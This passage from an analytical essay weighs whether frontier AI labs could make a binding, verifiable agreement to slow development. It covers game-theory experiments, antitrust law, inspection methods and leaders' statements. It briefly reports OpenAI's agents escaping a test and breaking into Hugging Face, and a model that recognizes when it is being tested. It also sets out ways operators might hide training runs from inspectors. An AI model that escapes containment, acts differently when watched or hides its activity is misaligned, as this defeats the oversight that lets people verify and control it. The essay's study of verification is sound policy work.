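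The labs could instead agree on a threshold of their own, such as a set score on a test of dangerous abilities. That would not restore the incentives of the 150-chip game, because crossing an agreed threshold doesn't itself cause the disaster. There would have to be a separate penalty for crossing it.

### Talk, punishment and treaties

Reviewing earlier experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that communication often works in games where players mainly need to coordinate, but much less reliably where each player gains by defecting. It works best when a small group meets face to face and people can extract promises from one another. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* likewise found that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. Talking helped cooperative players keep investing after the group had fallen behind,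 but had no effect on the real free riders.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Many paid to punish free riders with no prospect of getting the money back, and they punished more heavily the further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose sharply as a result.

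Unlike in the Zurich game, the penalty falls on one person. If conditional cooperators can respond to a defector only by ceasing to cooperate, they also hurt everyone who kept the bargain. Labs are in that position if they can respond to a rival that breaks a slowdown only by racing again. A fine or the loss of access to advanced chips would affect only the offender.

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a treaty restricting trade with countries that stay out can make joining worthwhile for each country, provided it expects the others to join. They base this on the history of environmental treaties, since their own experiment did not include a binding agreement.

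### Races in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment completed by 340 people recruited online. Players raced in pairs, each running a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved the company 1.5 steps instead of 1 and always earned it 1.4 points more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at a random moment, and the company in front won 100 points. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with its share of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

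The experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Players chose Unsafe clearly more often only in the 10% version, which the experimenters added later.

A rival's behavior mattered more. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it next were about 2.4 times as high. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards and don't claim it shows cause and effect. But the pattern fits what the Zurich students wrote in their tables.

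The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis.

In this game, too, many people were conditional cooperators who started by choosing Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that people chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. Its rough classification puts half of them in a type that starts aggressively and then tends to copy the rival, and 39% in a type that starts cautiously. Language models' average Unsafe rates in the same game ranged from 17% to 83%, so they are a poor substitute for people here.

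Players in this experiment could not talk or make promises, and only the winner faced the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments and coordinated slowdowns to future work. Their study shows how quickly people copy a rival's recklessness, but doesn't test whether they would keep a promise to stop.

War games let players negotiate, but they are not controlled experiments. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies for four or five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. International agreements and challenges to them came up repeatedly. In the European crisis exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van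 Soest and colleagues, 2026), international negotiations moved too slowly to help, and governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Both papers report organizers' impressions, and players may act differently because they know the exercise is about AI risk.

### Students are not companies

The Zurich students earned about $21 on average and needed nobody's permission to be generous. A lab's chief executive who holds back a model may give up billions of dollars, much of it other people's money, and his board can replace him. The heads of frontier labs have also come through years of competition for investors and staff, which may have removed those most inclined to hold back. For both reasons, the experiments may overstate how readily companies would cooperate.

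Other differences point the opposite way. Fischbacher and colleagues limited their pessimistic forecast to anonymous interactions. There are few frontier labs, and their leaders know one another and are in constant contact, so a leader who breaks a promise has to keep dealing with the people he made it to. The leaders can also negotiate for months, whereas the students in Magdeburg exchanged two numbers through a computer. But the students knew they would learn exactly what each player had contributed, and a lab has no such record of its rivals' training runs.

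## Law and verification: whether the labs could make a binding agreement

A lab could check whether its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down only if those rivals let someone inspect their training runs. To make the promise binding, the labs would also need a penalty for breaking it. According to Fortune (2026), the labs want the government to provide both, with neutral rules that apply to every company at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The labs may have good reasons to wait for the government, since US antitrust law might treat a private pact as a cartel, and no pact among American companies would bind China.

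### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to restrict output, since competitors who all produce less can charge more.

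*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how this rule could apply to a slowdown. Labs that agree to stop developing and releasing models are agreeing to produce less. Even under the rule of reason, their concern for safety might not help them. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A lab that told a court AI competition is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

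Courts are more lenient when competitors need common rules to have a product at all. Sports teams must agree on the size of the field and on how much violence to allow, so a hockey league can require helmets with little legal risk. AI labs don't need common rules to sell their models. But Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a pause triggered by outside tests, because the catastrophic risks fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale.

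Much depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other labs pause similar work:

- If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
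- If the labs sign a contract with one another, the risk is considerable.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, the pause is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still halts another lab's work.
- If a law requires the pause, the labs don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Competitors don't break Section 1 just by watching and copying one another. A lab could therefore slow down publicly and speed up again if its rivals didn't follow. That might be enough in an assurance game, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the labs need penalties. A contract with penalties would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement. Felstead points out that notification and verification would too, so the features that would make a pause work also make it legally riskier.

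Inspection could create antitrust risk even without a pause. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the Justice Department has argued competitors can violate Section 1 just by exchanging information, even in aggregate form. A detailed report on a rival's training runs might reveal when its next model was due. An outside inspector who told the other labs only whether a rival was within the limit would reveal much less.

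State attorneys general and customers can sue, as the department can, and the courts can award triple damages. If a pause cost customers $1 billion, the labs could owe $3 billion.

These companies do take antitrust risks when they have enough to gain. OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are building the Stargate data centers together, although Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School argues that the venture threatens competition, according to Fortune (2025). The comparison with a pause is imperfect, because building data centers adds to output and a pause reduces it. The danger of a lawsuit is also real. ProMarket warned that even an alliance of AI companies for sharing safety practices risked violating Section 1.

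### What a waiver or a statute would add

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects competitors who do research together. Courts must judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, which in the example above would be $1 billion. Felstead thinks labs could probably use the act to design safety tests together or exchange benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict the provision of a product or service, so it may not cover a pause. He suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses when the labs discover a specific danger.

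Amodei asked in September for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", in a footnote quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight. If a waiver were only a promise by the federal agencies not to sue, customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and the next administration could withdraw the promise. New agency guidelines would have the same weakness. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbor for work on AI safety. One safe harbor in the old guidelines covered collaborators with at most 20% of a market, which would be little use to the leading labs.

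An exemption passed by Congress could block private lawsuits as well. Congress passed one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for risks from frontier models. The draft covers exchanging information and assistance, so it might need broader wording to cover a pause. Even with an exemption, the labs would have to agree on terms, and any of them could refuse to join.

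A law that required every frontier lab to slow down would bind even the unwilling ones. A lab doesn't need its rivals' consent to ask Congress for such a law, and Amodei has since proposed one. So antitrust law is a good reason not to sign a private pact, but it doesn't excuse a leader who fails to ask for legislation.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Inspectors would have to measure different things under different rules. To enforce a cap on the computing power that goes into one model, they would count chips and the hours those chips spent training it. To enforce a safety checkpoint, they would have to test what the model can do. To enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement, they would have to know what a lab's own models were doing inside the company.

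Computing power is the easiest of these to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that inspectors would have to confirm that data centers do only what their owners declare and that nobody has a secret one. Inspectors could use security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They could also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The methods that depend on people need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

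A power meter can help detect AI training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter outside the operator's control. In five-minute samples, they detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

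Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, though, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, this method also took 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. They haven't tested the meter on a real data center, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. If it works in practice, rivals could learn of a broken promise within days, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing depends on that delay being short.

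A meter on a lab's power supply cannot show what the lab is using a finished model for. If a lab ran thousands of copies of its best model to design the next one, the readings would presumably look much like those from serving customers.

A meter is also useless at a data center that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures the size of a site by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match its power. It concludes that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more, because the cooling equipment is visible from space. One program that reads satellite images found every data center in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four that drew less. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container. But even for sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, nobody can rule out a secret one if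 its owner is trying to hide it.

How much a secret site matters depends on the cap on training runs. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest cap is 10²⁴ calculations and the loosest is 10²⁷. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a rough figure for an H100 in training, a secret site with 10,000 chips would reach the strictest cap in about three days and the loosest in about eight years. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the loosest in nine or ten months.

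Research leaves fewer traces than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so frontier researchers would still need bigger, more visible tests. The paper lists 28 ways to check on research, including rewards for whistleblowers and resident inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

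Another problem with safety checkpoints is that a model may recognize the tests. Rodriguez says OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. An inspector can confirm that a lab ran a test and reported the score honestly, but the score means little if the model behaved well because it recognized the test.

Most of these gaps matter more between countries than between American labs. A well-known company would find it hard to hide a huge data center from its own staff, its chip supplier and the government. Within the United States, the hardest thing to check is probably what the models do inside the labs. Embedded evaluators could examine that, and Holland & Knight notes that a lab can admit them without coordinating with any competitor.

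### Whether China would stop

Even if American labs could police one another, Chinese labs might overtake them while they slowed down. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the US is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That doesn't tell us how many months ahead the US is. If the lead were six months, and American labs halved their speed while Chinese labs kept up the old American pace, China would catch up in a year. If the lead were two months, it would take four months. So competition with China is a stronger argument against a long American slowdown than against a short one.

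Export controls could give American labs more time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the US keeps its lead through strict controls on chip exports and very strong security around its models. But export controls are only a partial substitute for an agreement, because they address the race between countries and not the one among American labs. They don't make those labs spend the extra time on safety.

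They may also make an agreement harder to reach. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said China naturally views American proposals for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

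After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue, according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The channel was still under development on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

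None of this limits what anyone may build. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. McGuire thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

Amodei is probably right that China would keep going if the democracies alone stopped. But a conditional pause depends on whether China would stop if it could verify that the US had stopped too. The failed talks in Switzerland are some evidence that it wouldn't, but they took place before the models of 2026 alarmed both governments, and American officials have hardly pursued the question since. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers showed almost no support for formal talks with China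 on governing AI.

### Impossible, or hardly tried

The case against binding coordination is strongest when the aim is a long halt among countries that distrust one another. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that better algorithms make any chips that escape control more dangerous each year. Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites, which are much harder to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for governments that stop trusting the monitoring, which is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would also end the income from today's AI services.

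Restarting would be difficult too. Somebody would have to decide when the next model was safe enough to build, and Carlsmith doubts that countries could easily do this together without showing one another their algorithms. He also worries that a body with the authority to decide would concentrate power.

He nevertheless wants governments to develop ways to slow AI development in case they need them. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. These controls would not have to be perfect, because a developer that must hide its work in small sites and use two or three times the computing power will progress more slowly, which is the purpose of pacing.

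Much of the verification technology hasn't been built yet, but nobody has tried and failed to build it. Baker and colleagues call for better sensors, pilot programs, and teams that test the system by trying to cheat it. The objections are convincing against a worldwide halt lasting decades but much weaker against a law that slows American labs for some months. Such a law wouldn't need China's consent or a worldwide search for secret data centers.

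### Which obstacles the companies could remove

| Who could act | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| The companies themselves | Outsiders cannot see how the labs use their models; data centers lack independent meters; the labs don't know how the Justice Department would treat a particular plan |
| The US government, which the companies can lobby | Labs could face lawsuits over a joint pause; no law binds unwilling labs; verification research needs money; US officials have little interest in negotiating limits with China |
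| Nobody at the companies | China might refuse or cheat; small groups can do important research on a few chips |

To address the last obstacle in the first row, companies can describe a proposed joint venture to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. The department's answer would not stop a customer from suing, but a refusal would at least give the labs a specific rule to ask Congress to change.

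The companies also have some influence over the obstacles in the last row. They can lobby for an offer that might interest China in a treaty, though they can't make it sign one. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the US could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some broad bans with narrower rules. That would give China a reason to accept inspection, and American chip companies a reason to support it.

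## What company leaders said from 2023 to August 2026

The companies could start removing some of these obstacles themselves, but they have reason to only if their leaders really would prefer a general slowdown. By August 2026, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk had all said they favored slowing down under some condition. They disagreed about how much to slow down and who else would have to join.

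### A pause letter and a new company

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

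Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause about two weeks after he incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023. When he announced the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

Musk broke no promise by starting a lab, since the letter was about a joint pause that never happened. But he had little to lose from a pause. His company had no model close to GPT-4, so six months without progress at OpenAI would have helped it catch up. His signature is therefore about equally consistent with fearing AI and with wanting to delay a competitor.

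Altman didn't sign the letter and complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. But in a February 2023 essay he had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", the computing power used for new models. In May he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. If that was true, OpenAI was already doing roughly what the letter's signatories wanted, though nobody outside the company could check and Altman didn't call it a pause. Later that month he, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading labs could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capabilities, backed by an international agency.

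Hassabis didn't sign either. He said a six-month moratorium would be no use unless the whole world joined, including China, and asked who would monitor it. He also thought a ten-year moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and far more people could build powerful AI when the moratorium ended.

That last objection would apply even if every lab and country stopped, unless they also stopped improving chips. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile also doesn't depend on what rivals do. So in 2023 at least two of the leaders had doubts about a pause that coordination would not have removed.

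### A hunger strike for one sentence

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. According to Dazed, he wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if "all the other major AI companies in the West and China" did the same. Trazzi complained that many people wrongly thought he was demanding an immediate stop. He saw the statement as a first step toward a coordinated halt. Another hunger striker, Guido Reichstadter, was outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and did want the company to stop immediately.

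A leader who preferred a joint halt should have found Trazzi's demand easy to meet, since the promise would not have required DeepMind to act until everyone else had stopped. For the same reason, making the promise would have proved little. American and Chinese companies were very unlikely to all stop unless their governments made them, so asking Hassabis to call for government action would have been a harder test.

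The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published the following month, was a test of that kind. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not sign.

A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, argues that there is "not much daylight" between the statement and what Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have said in public. But the two differ considerably, because a person can want AI to arrive five years later without wanting the public to have a veto over whether it arrives at all. The leaders' refusal to sign is good evidence that they don't want this kind of prohibition, but weak evidence about whether they want to go slower.

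### Davos, January 2026

Hassabis and Amodei spoke together at Davos in January 2026, in a session called "The Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Hassabis thought it was five to ten years away, and Amodei thought it could take as little as one or two.

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting" so society could adjust, but that this would require coordination. He also thought the world needed minimum safety standards for releasing AI. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years.

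After wishing that AGI would turn out to be harder to build, Amodei asked why they couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied that he could just slow down. Amodei said they couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

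This condition is unusually specific. It depends on a US government decision about chip exports and doesn't require China's consent. But Amodei seems too confident about the next step. He and Hassabis would also have had to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Meta, and find a form of agreement that antitrust law permits.

When Minton Beddoes said at the end that everybody should hope AGI took longer, one of the two men answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributed the line to Amodei. The Forum's speech-recognition transcript and the transcript published by A Letter a Day both attribute it to Hassabis. He had just been speaking, so he probably said it. The attribution matters little here, because both men had already said they would like more time.

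Hassabis went further in a separate interview at Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, and he said, "I think so." Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* reports that he then described wanting something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, where the world's best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

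Hassabis came close to making the promise Trazzi had wanted, but he spoke of advocating a pause and didn't say that DeepMind would halt. The project he described would still end in AGI.

Nonzero called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other companies to be willing soon. It still considered him sincere about international cooperation, which he has favored for years. He had proposed a "CERN for AGI" at an earlier discussion with Amodei, in Paris in 2025. Shortly before Davos, when memory chip shortages were among the things slowing AI, he told Semafor that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

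Amodei and Hassabis can both truthfully say they would slow down under the right conditions, but they disagree about what those conditions are. Hassabis wants the whole world to join, while Amodei would like to slow down once China is safely behind. As Nonzero points out, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* wanted a coalition of democracies to deny authoritarian countries key technologies and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The two aims are hard to satisfy together, because when Americans have tried to discuss AI risks, Chinese officials have complained about the chip controls that would reassure Amodei.

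### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

In an essay published on June 4, 2026, Anthropic endorsed having an option to slow down. It wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what would trigger and end the pause, and who would settle disputes. Anthropic did not answer these questions or ask for a law in the essay, but it promised to organize discussions with policymakers and other labs.

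Anthropic also wrote that the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous", because a lab that continued while others paused could take the lead. Those are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the company's conditional promise makes sense only if verification would expose cheaters quickly. But Anthropic offered little hope of getting verification in time, writing that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build and "We don't have that long."

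Some readers thought Anthropic had asked for more than it had. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described a call for the major labs to slow down or stop temporarily. Fudan also questioned the timing, since Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion only days before. A warning that Claude might soon build its own successor could impress investors, but a real pause would threaten the growth they were hoping to buy, so the timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

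OpenAI's leaders responded within days. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an international organization should eventually coordinate the leading AI projects and make it possible to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman had proposed a very similar idea in 2023, which suggests that he didn't come up with it just for this response.

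The first of OpenAI's three main goals in the same post was to build an automated AI researcher. The Decoder saw a tension between this goal and the proposal for slowing down. Altman and Pachocki justified the goal by saying that humans will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If that is right, slowing down automated research would also slow some of the safety work that a slowdown is supposed to make time for. OpenAI would then have a reason to keep building even if all its rivals were ready to stop, so competition can't be its whole explanation for continuing.

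### A letter about tools

Altman sounded more urgent in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. According to Axios, he told reporters on July 29 that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of a new employee petition.

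The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, slightly fewer than the press reported. They include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

No company would have to slow down if the government granted this request. The signatories said only that the world may need "the option to buy time" and didn't specify when to use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

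Some signatories wanted more than the joint text. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A statement signed by more than a thousand people shows the minimum they agree on, so Amodei's signature adds little to what Anthropic had already said in June.

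| Who and when | Words | What he or they favored | Condition | Role for government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2023 | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | Pause | All key actors, verifiably | Moratorium if labs didn't agree |
| Altman, February to May 2023 | "limit the rate of growth of compute" | Slow down later | Leading labs agree | Licensing; later an international agency |
| Hassabis, January 2026 (with Amodei) | "slightly slower pace" | Slow down somewhat | Coordination | International minimum standards |
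| Hassabis, January 2026 (Bloomberg) | "I think so" | Advocate a pause | All big AI companies; worldwide minimum standards | International cooperation |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "I prefer your timelines" | Slow down by some years | Enforceable deal with China, or no chip sales to it | Export controls |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" | Slow down or pause | Others at or near the frontier do so verifiably | None requested in the essay |
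| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | "slowing frontier development when needed" | Keep the option | Coordinated action; no trigger given | International organization |
| Altman, July 2026 | "the need to pace it" | Slow down as models improve | None given | Talks with the White House |
| Employees including Amodei, July 2026 | "the option to buy time" | Keep the option | International effort | Support for building the tools |

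### Desirable but impossible

Transformer described the Davos remarks as expressing "helplessness". Hassabis and Amodei both said a slowdown would be good, then immediately explained why they couldn't have one. The forum post about the Superintelligence Statement is harsher and calls the leaders' insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". A leader who holds this belief can agree with his critics about the danger without changing what he does.

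Pessimism about a treaty was reasonable in January 2026, even if it was also convenient for company leaders. In the week of the Davos meeting, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a rupture in the international order, and Transformer itself doubted that any agreement relying on American good faith was within reach. But pessimism was a weaker reason for not asking for a treaty, because a leader who thinks one is unlikely but badly needed can ask governments to stop everyone, including himself, and admit that he doesn't expect them to.

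The best reply is that a leader who endorses an unreachable policy can lose influence he needs for reachable ones. Officials who think he is an alarmist may stop listening to him about security or chip exports. The risk was real in 2026. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay one of its own. She suggests that the petition's vague wording may have been a concession to that environment.

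More modest proposals also find allies more easily. Hassabis has suggested an industry-funded group that would work with government to review frontier models for dangers. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. But reviewing models doesn't necessarily slow anyone down, so winning support for such a group only partly answers the critics.

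A commenter on the forum post argues that people will call a leader a hypocrite if he calls for a prohibition while his own lab keeps building, which discourages him from doing so. The commenter suggests saying explicitly that any commitment applies only if the world succeeds in coordinating. Anthropic's June statement had roughly that form, so a company can evidently say this without disaster.

Saying that coordination will never happen also makes it less likely. Suppose five labs are in an assurance game, where each should pace if it thinks all four rivals are more likely than not to pace. If each lab gives each rival an independent 70% chance of pacing, it puts the chance that all four will at 24%, so all five race even though each would prefer that they all pace. If clear promises raised the 70% to 85%, the chance would be 52%, and all five would pace. A conditional promise could therefore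 be worth making even if the lab gives up nothing to make it, provided that rivals believe it. A leader who adds that the others would never agree undermines that promise.

### How much a statement can prove

When leaders say they want a joint slowdown, their statements are weaker evidence of sincerity if insincere leaders would often say the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of leaders who want a joint slowdown would say so, and that 60% of those who don't would also say it because it sounds responsible. An observer who was 50% confident that a leader wanted one should then be only 60% confident after hearing the statement. If only 10% of insincere leaders would say it, the observer should be 90% confident.

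Most of the statements in the table are of the first kind, because the speaker gave up almost nothing by making them. Consistency over several years makes such statements a little more credible, and Hassabis has been more consistent than Musk. They would be more credible still if leaders repeated them to audiences who didn't want to hear them. Anthropic told investors in a 2023 fundraising presentation that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", according to Nonzero. A company could predict this and still want a joint slowdown, but investors who believed the prediction would have been paying for a lead that a joint slowdown might take away.

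Leaders' statements are better evidence of what they oppose than of what they support. When Amodei calls a general halt undesirable, readers can believe him, because executives gain little by sounding less cautious than they are.

A precise enough statement can also let other people hold the speaker to it. Anthropic named a condition, and outsiders could one day check whether it was met and what the company did next. OpenAI has since said it will advocate global standards on when development should "slow or stop". But until somebody defines "when needed", nobody can show that Altman has failed to support slowing down when it was needed.

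## Which binding laws the companies supported and opposed, 2023 to early September 2026

Lobbying letters go to people who can impose the rules, so lobbying tests the effort premise better than interviews do. Since 2023 the labs have taken positions on about a dozen laws and proposals, which fall into four groups according to what they bind.

Disclosure laws make a lab publish its safety plans and report accidents. Testing laws make it check whether a model is dangerous, or let outsiders check. Release laws let someone keep a dangerous model from customers. Pace laws would limit how fast a lab may build more capable models, whether or not it releases them. On the lake with a thousand fish farms, the equivalents would be a sign showing whether a farm filters its waste, a test of its water, a ban on selling its fish, and a cap on its waste. Only the cap limits the waste directly, though a sales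 ban might persuade farmers to filter.

### Europe

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system. About a week later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's AI Act, but he took this back within days. In June Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to class general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" by default in the Act.

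The episode is only modest evidence against him. Lawmakers had designed the high-risk category largely for uses such as screening job applicants, and GPT-3 did not threaten anyone's survival. The Act did not limit the pace of AI development, so OpenAI was resisting paperwork and testing.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty.

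### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a harder test because it required more than disclosure and reached the governor's desk. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the state senate passed it 32–1. It covered only the largest models, roughly those that cost more than $100 million to train.

An early version of *SB 1047* would have required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a narrower requirement to set up a governance program before training and assess the model's risks before using or releasing it. A late version of the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties, or using it for almost anything except training and evaluation. The limit on use would apparently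 have ruled out using the model to design its successor.

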